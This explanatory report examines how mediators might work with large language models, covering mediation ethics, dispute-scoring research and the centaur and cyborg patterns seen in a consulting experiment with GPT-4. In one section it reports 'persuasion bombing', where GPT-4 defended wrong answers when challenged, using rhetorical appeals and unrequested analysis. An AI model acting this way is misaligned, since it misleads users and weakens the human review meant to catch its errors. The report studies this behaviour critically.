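# Human mediators working with AI: centaur and cyborg arrangements in dispute mediation

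## What does a mediator do, and what counts as a good result?

Mediation is a voluntary process in which a neutral third party, with no power to decide the outcome, helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement. Divorcing couples, companies in contract disputes, and colleagues who can no longer work together all use it. A mediator can now hand some of this work to a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to read and write ordinary language. The mediator can also work alongside the LLM throughout a case, or leave the conversation to it and step in when needed. Whether any of these arrangements serves the parties better than a mediator working alone depends on what the mediator's work consists of and on what counts as a good result, which mediators disagree about.

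### A neutral without the power to decide

A judge hears both sides and imposes a judgment under the law. An arbitrator works in private and makes a binding ruling, which the parties have agreed beforehand to accept. A mediator cannot impose any outcome, and UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, notes that mediation laws usually include this limit in their definition of mediation. A mediated settlement can still become enforceable, but the obligation comes from the parties' consent.

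Many countries require people to try mediation before they go to court, as Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedAIting with the Mediators*. Settling is still voluntary in those countries.

The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, is the best-known American statement of a mediator's duties. It treats neutrality as impartiality, defined as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice", and requires a mediator who cannot remain impartial to withdraw. It also requires party self-determination, meaning that each party makes a free and informed choice, without coercion, about both the process and the outcome, and may leave at any stage. The Standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them. They bar mediators from undermining self-determination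 to raise their settlement rate, a provision that matters to anyone measuring mediation. The drafters evidently thought that the settlement rate, the simplest statistic in the field, could become a source of pressure on the parties.

### How a mediation runs

Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and 5 in the United Arab Emirates, and mapped their work from preparation to closure.

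The mediator often begins with very little information and learns more in pre-mediation, which means interviewing and preparing each party privately before the parties negotiate. In these interviews the mediator learns the background and checks whether it is safe to proceed and whether each party is ready. The mediator also explains mediation and settles an agenda, both of which help build trust. All 21 mediators treated willingness to take part as the main test of whether a case suits mediation.

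Then the parties air their grievances, usually starting with the person who brought the complaint. Workplace and small-claims mediators mostly do this with everyone in one room. In divorce and business cases, the parties are more often uncomfortable together, so the mediator may go back and forth between separate rooms, which is called shuttle diplomacy. The stated complaint may not be the one that matters. One mediator gave the example of a person who wants the temperature turned down but is really distressed about an uncle's death from pneumonia three years earlier.

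During the negotiation, the mediator asks open questions and summarizes each party's statements back to them in order to find the interests behind the demands. Mediation textbooks teach this with a story about two people who want the same orange. One wants the pulp and the other wants the rind, so cutting it in half gives each less than they could have had.

Thirteen of the 21 mediators described using the caucus, a private meeting between the mediator and one party. A party can concede a weakness there without losing face in front of someone they distrust. The caucus also suits reality testing, in which the mediator asks questions that make a party check whether its expectations or a proposed deal are realistic. One mediator gave the example "Could you actually pay this?" Under the Model Standards, the mediator may not pass on anything from a private session without the consent of the person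 who disclosed it.

This arrangement gives the mediator considerable influence, because each party relies on the mediator for news from the other room. The American Bar Association's ethics committee addressed the problem in Formal Opinion 518, issued in October 2025 for lawyers who mediate. According to Waldman (2026), in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, the reasoning is that parties expect the other side's lawyer to bluff and discount what the lawyer says, but tend to take a neutral's statements at face value. Lawyer-mediators may therefore report that the other side calls $100,000 its last offer, but may not vouch for that claim if they know it is false.

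Eleven of the 21 mediators often close a case by drafting a written agreement, which the parties can take to court to make binding. One of them said that a complicated agreement, such as one for two people who will co-own a house and decide years later whether to sell it, can take seven hours to draft. Other cases end with a short note recording that the parties talked, or with no document.

### Three styles and their different ideas of success

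A facilitative mediator runs the conversation and leaves the solutions to the parties. In this approach, a good result is an informed decision that the parties recognise as their own. The divorce and workplace mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed mostly worked this way. One divorce mediator thought pushing an agreement would be overstepping, because she had no standing to tell people how to resolve their situation.

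An evaluative mediator also offers a view of the merits, such as what a court would probably award, and may suggest terms. A good result under this approach is a settlement that compares well with what each side could expect elsewhere. Business and small-claims mediators tended toward this approach. Opinion 518 permits some evaluation. In Waldman's example, the mediator may predict that a court would set damages between $250,000 and $500,000, but may not tell the party that accepting $400,000 is in its best interest. Waldman doubts that this distinction works in practice, since a mediator can supply enough accurate information to make the conclusion obvious.

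Transformative mediation aims to change how the parties deal with each other. Each should leave better able to speak and decide for themselves and to see the other's position. An agreement is welcome but secondary. Several of the interviewed mediators judged success in a similar way without using the term "transformative". For one, success meant that two people could go back to a pleasant or at least neutral relationship.

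When two colleagues ease the tension between them and leave on better terms but sign no agreement, the mediation counts as a failure if success is measured by settlements. A transformative mediator would call it a success, and a facilitative mediator might well agree.

Working mediators also cross these lines. One of the 21 described a husband who wanted his wife on the street, and said that he kept working on the husband until the terms were fair. That mediator cared about what the deal contained as well as whether the parties chose it freely. Waldman makes a related objection to Opinion 518, which describes the lawyer-mediator's role as helping to resolve the dispute regardless of where a party's interest lies. She had always understood the job as helping both parties do better than they would by handing the decision to someone else, and she is unsure what value the field offers otherwise.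 Her objection seems right to us in at least one respect. A settlement can leave a party worse off than no settlement, and a measure of success that cannot account for this is incomplete.

A mediator's style also affects comparisons between humans and AI. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, suggest that LLM mediators may naturally lean towards the evaluative style, because theirs proposed trade-offs much more often than untrained human mediators did. A measure that rewards well-chosen proposals will tend to favour such a system, even though a facilitative mediator might disapprove of its approach.

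### Why anger works in a deal and backfires in a dispute

Negotiation researchers have mostly studied deal-making, in which people look ahead to a possible gain. A car buyer who dislikes one dealer's terms can try another. Anger in deal-making often signals that the speaker has reached a limit, and the other side may concede something to save the deal.

A dispute starts when one side makes a claim about a perceived wrong and the other rejects it. The two sides already have a relationship that has gone badly, and they cannot pick a different opponent. When one side gets angry, the other tends to hear a further accusation and make one in return. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people then stop looking for a compromise and try to overpower each other, by appealing to violated rights or threatening to sue. Each move gives the other side a new grievance, and the resulting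 harm can exceed the original injury.

KODIS is a large collection of simulated disputes between a buyer and a seller, conducted by text chat with participants from more than 75 countries. About 18% of its disputes ended without agreement, compared with 3.5% in CaSiNo, a comparable collection of deal-making chats about a camping trip. The timing of the anger in KODIS fits the theory. Buyers generally started out angrier than sellers. In the chats that failed, sellers responded with anger and buyers grew angrier, while in the chats that ended in agreement, sellers did not return the anger and buyers calmed down.

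This is reasonable evidence for a spiral, but not proof. The two collections used different scenarios, so the gap in impasse rates may have other causes. An LLM rated the emotions, and Hale and colleagues had no independent human ratings to check its ratings against. Sellers who never intended to settle may also have been angrier from the start. People also differ in how they respond to anger. Earlier research found that people in a vulnerable position may not respond to anger with anger, and that anger provokes retaliation more readily in cultures where a person's worth depends on the regard of others.

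In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues describe a mediator's task in a heated dispute as moving the parties' attention from the past wrong to a possible agreement. A mediator can do this without keeping them calm. Hale and Gratch cite a survey of professional mediators which found that most encourage the free expression of emotion. Less anger may help the parties settle, but it is hard to count as a good result in itself.

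### Measuring the result

The impasse rate is the share of mediations that end without agreement. It is simple and objective, but it doesn't show whether a party sensibly refused a bad offer or both parties missed a good one.

Joint gains are the total value that an agreement gives both parties, measured by what each says it cares about. If two people want the same orange, one for the pulp and the other for the rind, giving each the part they want produces larger joint gains than cutting the orange in half. Joint gains reflect the quality of a deal, which the impasse rate doesn't measure, but calculating them requires someone to put numbers on what people want.

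Subjective ratings come from asking the parties. KODIS uses a short form of the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire that covers feelings about the terms, the process, oneself (did I lose face?) and the relationship with the other party. In a sample of 406 chats, expressed emotion accounted for almost half of the variation in how people felt about the process and the other party. When Hale and colleagues fitted a model to half of the chats between Americans and tested it on the rest, it explained less of the variation, just under a quarter when averaged over the four kinds of feeling.

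Procedural fairness overlaps with these ratings but differs from them. A party who never learned of a better option may still rate the process as perfectly fair. The Model Standards make procedural fairness a duty of the mediator, however the parties feel about it afterwards.

Most parties probably care most about whether the agreement lasts, but this measure has the least evidence behind it. One mediator interviewed by Garcia Ayala and colleagues had a case reopen after a year because a spouse had not yet reviewed the agreement with a lawyer and would not sign it. The KODIS paper cites earlier work in which people's feelings about an agreement and about the other party predicted follow-through better than the objective terms did. Subjective ratings are therefore a useful substitute for measuring follow-through, but the KODIS disputes can't test it directly because participants don't have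 to live with their agreements.

### Scoring a dispute over a jersey

Hale and Gratch's scenario, borrowed from KODIS, shows how researchers quantify a dispute. A buyer orders what they believe is a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew and receives a generic one. The seller insists that they never promised a particular player's jersey in the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a damaging review of the other. Each reads a version of events in which they are right, so they argue about the facts as well as the remedy.

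The buyer and seller have four things to settle: the refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review and any apologies. Before the chat, each party weights its aims by dividing 100 points among them. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, an LLM always played the buyer, with weights fixed at the average for buyers in KODIS. Human participants played the seller and chose their own weights.

| Aim | Buyer's weight (fixed) | Seller's weight (average) |
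|---|---|---|
| Refund: to get it (buyer) or avoid it (seller) | 57 | 38.9 |
| Have the other side's review withdrawn | 16 | 30.3 |
| Keep one's own review up | 14 | 15.7 |
| Receive an apology | 13 | 15.1 |

A party's score is the sum, over all four aims, of the weight multiplied by the level achieved:

U = Σ (weight × level achieved)

Each party's score runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both. If either party walks away, both score 0. Joint points are the sum of the two scores.

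Suppose the parties agree on a full refund, withdraw both reviews and exchange no apologies. The buyer gets 57 points for the refund and 16 for the withdrawal of the seller's review, for a total of 73. The seller gets only 30.3, for the withdrawal of the buyer's review. The joint score is 103.3. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below, all without apologies.

| Agreement | Buyer | Seller | Joint |
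|---|---|---|---|
| No refund, both reviews kept | 14 | 54.6 | 68.6 |
| No refund, both reviews withdrawn | 16 | 69.2 | 85.2 |
| Partial refund, both reviews withdrawn | 44.5 | 49.75 | 94.25 |
| Full refund, both reviews withdrawn | 73 | 30.3 | 103.3 |

The best and worst of these deals differ by 34.7 points. Most of the difference comes from giving each party what it values more than the other does. The buyer gains 57 points from the refund, and the seller loses 38.9. The seller gains 30.3 points if the buyer withdraws the review, and the buyer loses 14.

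Researchers call the room for such trades integrative potential. They calculate it as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, which measures how closely the weights match in their proportions. Integrative potential is 1 when the parties care about entirely different things and 0 when their priorities match. For this buyer and the average seller it is less than 0.1, since both care most about the refund. Individual sellers varied widely, so some disputes offered much more room for trades.

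The joint score doesn't measure how the points are divided between the two sides. The seller does far better under the deal with the lowest joint score than under the deal with the highest, so a joint gain can leave one side worse off. Withdrawing both reviews without a refund, by contrast, is better for both sides than the lowest-scoring deal.

That lowest-scoring deal, with no refund, both reviews left up and no apologies, leaves the parties where they were before the chat began, which is also where they end up if someone walks out. Yet they score 68.6 points for agreeing to it and zero for leaving. A mediator who got people to sign any deal at all would therefore raise average joint points, so this measure partly reflects the impasse rate. Real parties also have alternatives, such as a court claim, that may be worth more than zero.

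Under this scoring, each party gains points for receiving an apology and loses none for giving one, so mutual apologies raise the score of the best deal from 103.3 to 131.4. But people act as though they lose something by apologising. In one transcript from the experiment, the buyer refuses to apologise unless the seller admits a mistake, and the negotiation collapses immediately afterwards.

The weights may also be unstable. Hale and Gratch asked participants to restate their preferences after the task, and the two rankings agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.58. Some of the difference may come from careless answers, and some from people changing their minds about what mattered, which a transformative mediator would regard as part of the purpose of mediation. The formula also doesn't measure whether the process was fair, how the parties felt, or whether the refund would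 arrive.

### Augmentation and synergy

Even after a measure is chosen, the claim that AI improves mediation could still refer to three comparisons. A study can compare AI alone with a human alone, a human who has AI with a human who does not, or the pair with whichever of the two does better alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "augmentation" to mean that a human with AI does better than the human alone, and "synergy" to mean that the pair does better than either alone.

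In one experiment they discuss, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people with the AI's help were right 69% of the time. That is augmentation, by 14 percentage points, but not synergy, because the AI did better alone. When the task was classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and the pair scored 90%, which is both augmentation and synergy.

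Augmentation can be the right test when the law or the parties insist on a human mediator. AI alone is then not an option, so what matters is whether the mediator does better with help. A claim that human supervision improves on AI needs the stricter comparison, which requires a group in which the AI works alone. Many studies lack one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 results on people working with generative AI, and only 171 came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself.

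Whether a mediator and an LLM do better together can also depend on how success is measured. They might find more joint gains than either would alone, but leave the parties feeling less fairly treated than if the mediator had worked without the LLM.

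## What do "centaur" and "cyborg" mean?

A centaur is a person who divides a job into tasks, gives some to the AI and does the rest. A cyborg works continually with the AI on each task, and an outsider may be unable to tell which parts the AI produced. A self-automator hands the whole job to the AI and accepts the result with little checking. Researchers settled on these labels after studying management consultants, but chess players had used the term "centaur" long before.

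### Centaurs in chess

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer, as Friedel (2026) recounts in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. A year later, in León, Spain, he played six games against Veselin Topalov in the first Advanced Chess event, in which each player could consult a computer before choosing a move. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov used the program Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0. Both could call up an engine, a program that calculates the best moves, and search a database of a million games. Kasparov hoped to combine human intuition and strategy with the machine's calculation and memory. This combination is called a centaur, after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse.

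The León event continued until 2002. *The Rise and Fall*, a history of the format on a personal website, describes the games as almost free of blunders and concludes that the pairs reached a level neither partner could have reached alone. The León matches could not test this claim of synergy, because both sides were always a grandmaster with a computer and no pair played against a computer alone.

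Later "freestyle" tournaments let teams with computers compete online. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win the June 2005 tournament, beating teams of strong grandmasters on the way. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary club standard. Since the grandmasters had far better chess judgement, the amateurs presumably won because they were better at running the computers, which includes deciding what to analyse and which program to believe when the programs disagreed. Kasparov similarly concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process can beat stronger opposition.

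This result also compares teams with other teams, and it came just as engines were overtaking people. In August 2005, two months after the amateurs' win, IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) reported that computers were beating grandmasters with growing ease, a shift it dated to October 2004. *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?* (2010) lists the main human-computer events, the best known of which took place between 1998 and 2006.

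Engines have since become far stronger than any person. A player who overrules one will usually make the position worse, so a human partner has fewer ways to help. Someone might still choose well between two engines, or notice a line of play that deserves a longer search, but whether that adds anything today is an open question. The León and freestyle results don't settle it, because they come from a time when the best players and the best engines were much closer in strength. For the same reason, they are weak evidence for a general claim that adding a person improves a machine's results.

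### The experiment with consultants

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested what happened when 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4, then the most capable LLM available. They first released their results in September 2023 and published the journal version in March 2026.

Each consultant first did a practice task without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus training in how to write instructions for it. Performance in the experiment could affect a consultant's bonus.

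About half the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and answer 18 questions about it, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 handled this kind of work well. The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would recommend the wrong brand if a consultant simply pasted in the materials.

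| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe task: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe task: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

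Consultants with GPT-4 produced better work in less time on the shoe task. Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports improvements of 31% for those who had scored in the lower half on the practice task and 11% for those in the upper half. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also asked specialists in shoe design to grade the answers, and their grades showed the benefit too.

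On the brand case, access to GPT-4 cut the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points on average. Because access was randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that it caused the drop. Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the drop to over-reliance, which fits the shorter working times. Trained consultants did worse than untrained ones, although the gap was only borderline significant.

Graders who did not know the right answer preferred the memos written with GPT-4, including the wrong ones. In the published figures, wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10 for coherence and persuasiveness, while correct memos written without it scored about 6. A manager who judged these memos by how well they read would often have picked the wrong advice.

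Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged technological frontier" because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The boundary also moves as models improve, so a current LLM may now handle the brand case correctly. The experiment had only one task beyond the frontier, and the researchers picked it for that reason, so the 19-point loss can't be used to estimate the effect on difficult work in general. The results show augmentation on the shoe task and the reverse on the brand case, but they can't establish synergy on either because no group consisted of GPT-4 working alone.

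Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the labels when they examined how some consultants had used GPT-4 on the brand case and still reached the right answer. One consultant worked out the recommendation without GPT-4, then gave it the supporting facts and asked it to draft the memo. The researchers called this centaur behaviour. Another asked GPT-4 to revise its own output and then told it to answer as a consultant would, which they called cyborg behaviour. Because both consultants had succeeded, the researchers did not rank one pattern above the other at this stage. They left the labels out of the journal version and pointed readers to a separate study.

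### Three patterns in the chat logs

Steven Randazzo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original experiment, presented that separate study in a working paper in December 2025. Four of them describe it in a magazine article, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026). Randazzo's team analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and 244 consultants who were choosing between the brands. The earlier experiment gave GPT-4 to 244 people on the same case, so these appear to be the same consultants, and the study should not count as independent confirmation.

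According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, the AI platform recorded and time-stamped each exchange, and the researchers also interviewed the consultants. The researchers looked at what people did with GPT-4 at each step of the work, such as asking for a formula, pushing back on an answer or pasting in all the data. They then organised the patterns by who selected what needed to be done and who worked out how to do it.

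| | Centaur | Cyborg | Self-automator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 14% | 60% | 27% |
| Who selects what to do | Consultant | Consultant | AI |
| Who works out how | Consultant | Largely the AI | AI |
| Accuracy | Highest | Below centaurs | Below centaurs |
| Persuasiveness | About equal to cyborgs | About equal to centaurs | Lowest |
| Skills gained | Knowledge of the subject | Skill in using AI | None |

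The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The two questions allow a fourth combination, in which the AI selects the tasks and the person works out how to do them, but no consultant worked that way.

Centaurs used GPT-4 to learn about an unfamiliar industry, find a method or polish text they had written. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the example of a consultant who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then used the formula it gave in Excel. A cyborg might have had GPT-4 do the calculation, questioned the result, added data and asked for another version. Cyborgs also broke the case into steps for GPT-4, gave it a role to play and pointed out contradictions in its answers.

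Self-automators typically put all the data into a single prompt and finished in one or two exchanges. In this group, 44% submitted GPT-4's text unchanged and the rest made only superficial edits. One of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, told Walsh that self-automation is probably more common in ordinary offices, because these consultants were highly motivated and knew that researchers were watching. The researchers think self-automation can save time on routine work that the AI does well, but that it was a poor fit for the brand case.

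The accuracy ranking has attracted the most attention, but the centaurs, who ranked first, were only 14% of the 244 participants, or about 34 people. If around 75% of them had chosen the right brand, the margin of error would be roughly 15 points either way. Candelon and colleagues give the order of the three groups but not the percentages, so it is hard to judge how large the centaurs' lead was.

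The ranking also leaves out the consultants who had no AI. About 65% of consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand, so the centaurs, as the most accurate group with GPT-4, must have done better than that. But they could still have done worse than the consultants without AI, 84.5% of whom were right.

Similar caution applies to the findings on skills. Consultants with GPT-4 spent about half an hour on the brand case. A centaur could learn a formula in that time, and a cyborg could learn which prompts worked, but it is too short to establish what happens to someone's expertise over months or years. The concern about self-automators is plausible, since people rarely learn from work they don't do, but it is still a prediction.

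### When a cyborg asks the AI to check itself

Cyborgs questioned GPT-4 often, and Candelon and colleagues found that this sometimes led them to accept a wrong answer. A consultant who doubted a recommendation would ask GPT-4 to check it. But an LLM bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, so the check was not independent. GPT-4 could reply with a confident justification of the same wrong brand, and the consultant could take this as confirmation, even though neither answer took proper account of the interviews. To catch the mistake, the consultant had to go back to the interview notes.

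The researchers examined these exchanges in another working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, and called the behaviour "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes how GPT-4 appealed to the consultants' logic, trust and emotions when they tried to check its work. It also produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which looks like more evidence and takes longer to check. According to Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, GPT-4 responded to challenges by intensifying its arguments when it should have reconsidered them.

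Stackpole reports that this finding covers 244 consultants, while Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, give 72. The smaller number may include only the consultants whose checking attempts the researchers analysed, but this is not clear from either account.

In an article from MIT Sloan, Lifshitz argues that systems like GPT-4 affirm the user's first approach and then escalate when challenged, and that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". "Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for having a person review or direct an AI's work. Her conclusion is broader than a study of one model and one business case can support. The evidence does show that asking the AI whether it is right is a weak form of review. Checking its work against separate evidence is a different form of review, and these consultants had such evidence in the interview notes.

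Downes, a writer on educational technology, objects that the study used a 2023 model and that the brand case may not have a correct answer. If it doesn't, a model that defended its recommendation was only doing what a business student might do in front of a sceptical professor. The first objection is fair, and researchers need to test current models to find out how often they behave this way. The second is less convincing, because 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the answer that the researchers counted as correct, which suggests that the materials did favour one brand.

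### Did the patterns cause the results?

The researchers randomised access to GPT-4 and the training, but the consultants chose for themselves whether to work as centaurs or cyborgs, and whatever led them to that choice may also have affected their accuracy. A consultant who spotted the important detail in the interviews early had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a recommendation, and might have used it only to tidy the memo. That person would count as an accurate centaur, but working as a centaur would not have caused the accuracy. Someone who was lost would have relied more on GPT-4 and might have chosen the wrong brand however they worked.

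Training could have a similar effect. Candelon and colleagues write that participants did not receive different instructions about how to work with the AI. Yet if these are the same 244 people as in the original experiment, 125 of them had received materials on using GPT-4 effectively and 119 had not. The trained group was right less often. If training also encouraged people to work as cyborgs or self-automators, some of the centaurs' lead could be because fewer of them were trained.

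A better test would randomly assign people to work in one pattern or another and check that they kept to it. Until someone runs one, the researchers' advice to encourage centaur behaviour when errors have serious consequences is a sensible hypothesis. It is plausible because a person who does the core analysis has to read the evidence. But a natural cyborg who is told to work as a centaur may not get the same results as someone who chose to work that way.

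The task matters too. GPT-4's analysis of the brand case was misleading, so that case favoured people who did their own. On the shoe task, where GPT-4 was strong, consultants who kept more of its wording tended to get higher grades. This is also only a correlation, but it suggests that the best pattern depends on whether the AI is good at the task, which the person often doesn't know in advance.

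*Interesting Reads This Week* (2026), a commentary on educational technology, treats "centaur" and "cyborg" as useful archetypes but warns that the categories are not rigid and that the sample was narrow. One person can work as a centaur on the figures and as a cyborg on the memo, so it is safer to apply the labels to a piece of work than to a person.

Both tasks were also business exercises that a consultant could do alone with written materials. Neither required winning the trust of two people who were angry with each other, so the accuracy ranking can't be applied to mediation without new evidence.

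### Authority and checking

The two questions behind the typology address control over how the work proceeds, which differs from the authority to approve or reject the result. A centaur chooses both the tasks and the method, while a cyborg leaves much of the method to the AI.

Every consultant had the authority to ignore GPT-4 completely and to decide which recommendation to submit. Self-automators had as much power to reject a bad answer as centaurs did, but hardly used it. Formal authority therefore can't explain the differences between the groups, and giving a person the final decision does not ensure that they will examine what they approve.

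The label also doesn't indicate how much checking takes place. A centaur who asks the AI for a formula may compare it with a textbook or use it straight away. A cyborg may question every answer but rely on the same AI to resolve the doubts. The AI can also check the human's work, as when a centaur writes a draft and asks the AI to find its faults.

Some frameworks make authority part of the definition. Lin (2025), writing about scientific research, proposes "agency configurations" that describe how authority is distributed between humans and AI. In mediation, an arrangement in which the AI talks to the parties and a mediator can take over is also defined partly by who may intervene, which "centaur" and "cyborg", as commonly used, do not specify.

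The finished work shows little about what supervision took place. Candelon and colleagues point out that a cyborg who argues with the AI for an hour and then accepts its final version can leave the same record of edits as a self-automator who accepts the first one. An organisation that counts edits would treat the two alike.

Anyone who wants supervision therefore has to specify it separately from the working pattern. They have to state who can reject the AI's output, what that person must examine before accepting it, and when that person must step in. For the brand case, the rule could have been that nobody may submit a recommendation before reading the interview notes and comparing them with the spreadsheet. Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators could all have followed this rule, although self-automators would have lost some of the time they saved.

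## How can a mediator and an AI share a case?

The consultants in the BCG experiment wrote memos that nobody else read until they submitted them. A mediator works in front of two people who react to every message, and a badly worded one can do damage before anyone corrects it. Alongside the centaur and cyborg labels, four questions help to describe how a mediator and an LLM share a case:

- Who talks to the parties?
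- Who drafts the messages, summaries and proposals?
- Who approves a message before the parties receive it?
- Who can stop the process?

Any party can leave a mediation, whoever runs it. Arrangements differ in who can stop the AI and have a person take over, and in whether the person with that power would know there was a reason to use it.

Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy's *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* lists other classifications, based on the extent of human involvement, the stage at which AI enters, the legal function it performs and what is at stake. "Human involvement" is too broad here because it covers both a mediator who approves every message and one who can only interrupt, and the second may see a bad message after the parties do.

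### Technology as a "fourth party"

Online dispute resolution began in the mid-1990s, when people started buying from distant strangers over the internet and had no practical way to settle small quarrels with them. In 2001 Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin named the technology the "fourth party". The two disputants are the first and second parties, and the mediator or other neutral is the third. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy explain that the fourth party could either support the human neutral or replace them.

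Software was handling some disputes on its own and helping people with others well before LLMs. According to Colorado Lawyer's *Embracing the Inevitable*, eBay was handling more than 90% of its 60 million disputes a year without human intervention by 2014. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) describes technology as a "fourth party" that works alongside the mediator. One of its examples is Rechtwijzer, a Dutch platform that collected each side's priorities, looked for points of agreement and recommended solutions. Vertin (2024) applies the term to ToneMeter, which checks the tone of messages between parents while the parents choose their own words.

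The metaphor is a useful reminder that software influences a mediation even when a human is in charge, for instance by flagging some messages and not others. But it is too broad, covering both a spell-checker and a replacement for the mediator. This mattered less when the software mostly processed forms and suggested standard text. An LLM can hold the whole conversation, so people need to specify which role they mean.

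### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who talks to the parties | Who drafts | Who approves before sending | Who can stop the AI | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting between sessions | Mediator | AI | Mediator | Mediator | Centaur |
| AI interviews before the session | AI, then mediator | AI | Nobody during the interview | The party, or a mediator who is watching | Centaur |
| Private live suggestions | Mediator | AI and mediator | Mediator | Mediator | Cyborg, if the exchange is continual |
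| AI-led mediation with a human on call | AI | AI | Nobody | A mediator who is watching or gets an alert | Neither |

**Drafting between sessions.** The mediator runs the sessions alone, then gives an LLM the notes and asks for a summary, a list of open issues or a draft agreement. This is centaur work because the mediator chooses the task and the AI never contacts the parties. It could save a lot of time on complicated agreements. The mediator has time to check the draft against the notes, and the parties read any agreement before they sign it. A summary gets less scrutiny because the mediator may be its only reader.

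The Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* reports that the mediator Robert Bergman and his team, while designing the mediation software NextLevel, concluded that chatbots should not make decisions in mediation.

**An AI can interview the parties before the session.** Each party talks privately to an LLM, and the mediator reads a report before meeting them. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) presents such a system for the preparation that mediators often shorten or skip because they lack time and money. This is also centaur work, because the mediator delegates this stage to the AI and still handles the negotiation.

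When an LLM questions a party, the mediator can approve a list of questions in advance but not the follow-up questions that the LLM composes in reply to an answer. The mediator also loses an early chance to check on safety and build trust. If the report comes with the full transcript, the mediator can check both sides of the conversation. Each party needs to know, before typing anything, that the mediator will read the transcript.

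**Private live suggestions.** The mediator talks to the parties while an LLM follows the conversation and suggests questions or replies that only the mediator can see. If the mediator keeps accepting, changing and rejecting these suggestions, the arrangement is a cyborg one, because the mediator and the LLM are working on the same task together. Asking for a single draft when talks stall is closer to a centaur arrangement.

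The mediator approves everything here, but may have very little time to do it. Mediators can think about a draft when a text exchange runs over several days, but in a live session they have to read the suggestion while one party is speaking and the other is getting upset.

In **AI-led mediation with a human on call**, the AI interviews the parties, carries messages and proposes terms. A mediator monitors the case and can take over. Nobody approves individual messages, so the mediator's influence depends on noticing a problem and acting in time.

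A single case can combine these arrangements. A mediator might let an LLM do the first interviews, then use its live suggestions in the joint session and ask it for a draft agreement at the end.

### LLMediator: three uses of the same model

Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef (2023) built *LLMediator*, an experimental platform that shows how much depends on who sees a draft first. Two of them worked at the Cyberjustice Laboratory in Montreal, which had already developed a platform for consumer disputes in Quebec. The paper reports that 70% of cases on that earlier platform settle, 45% in negotiation and 25% in mediation. LLMediator is a text chat with GPT-4 added in three places.

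**Rewording hostile messages.** When a party writes a message, the platform scans it for inflammatory words. If it finds any, GPT-4 writes a version that is meant to keep the content but sound less confrontational. A party can also request a rewrite of a message the platform hasn't flagged. The sender decides whether to send the new version, edit it or send the original, and the mediator has no part in this.

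Westermann and colleagues considered sending the calmer version automatically, but worried about misunderstandings and about putting words in someone's mouth. They also had some reason to think a prompt could be enough, citing a finding from Twitter that people asked to reconsider an offensive reply rewrote it or held it back 34% of the time.

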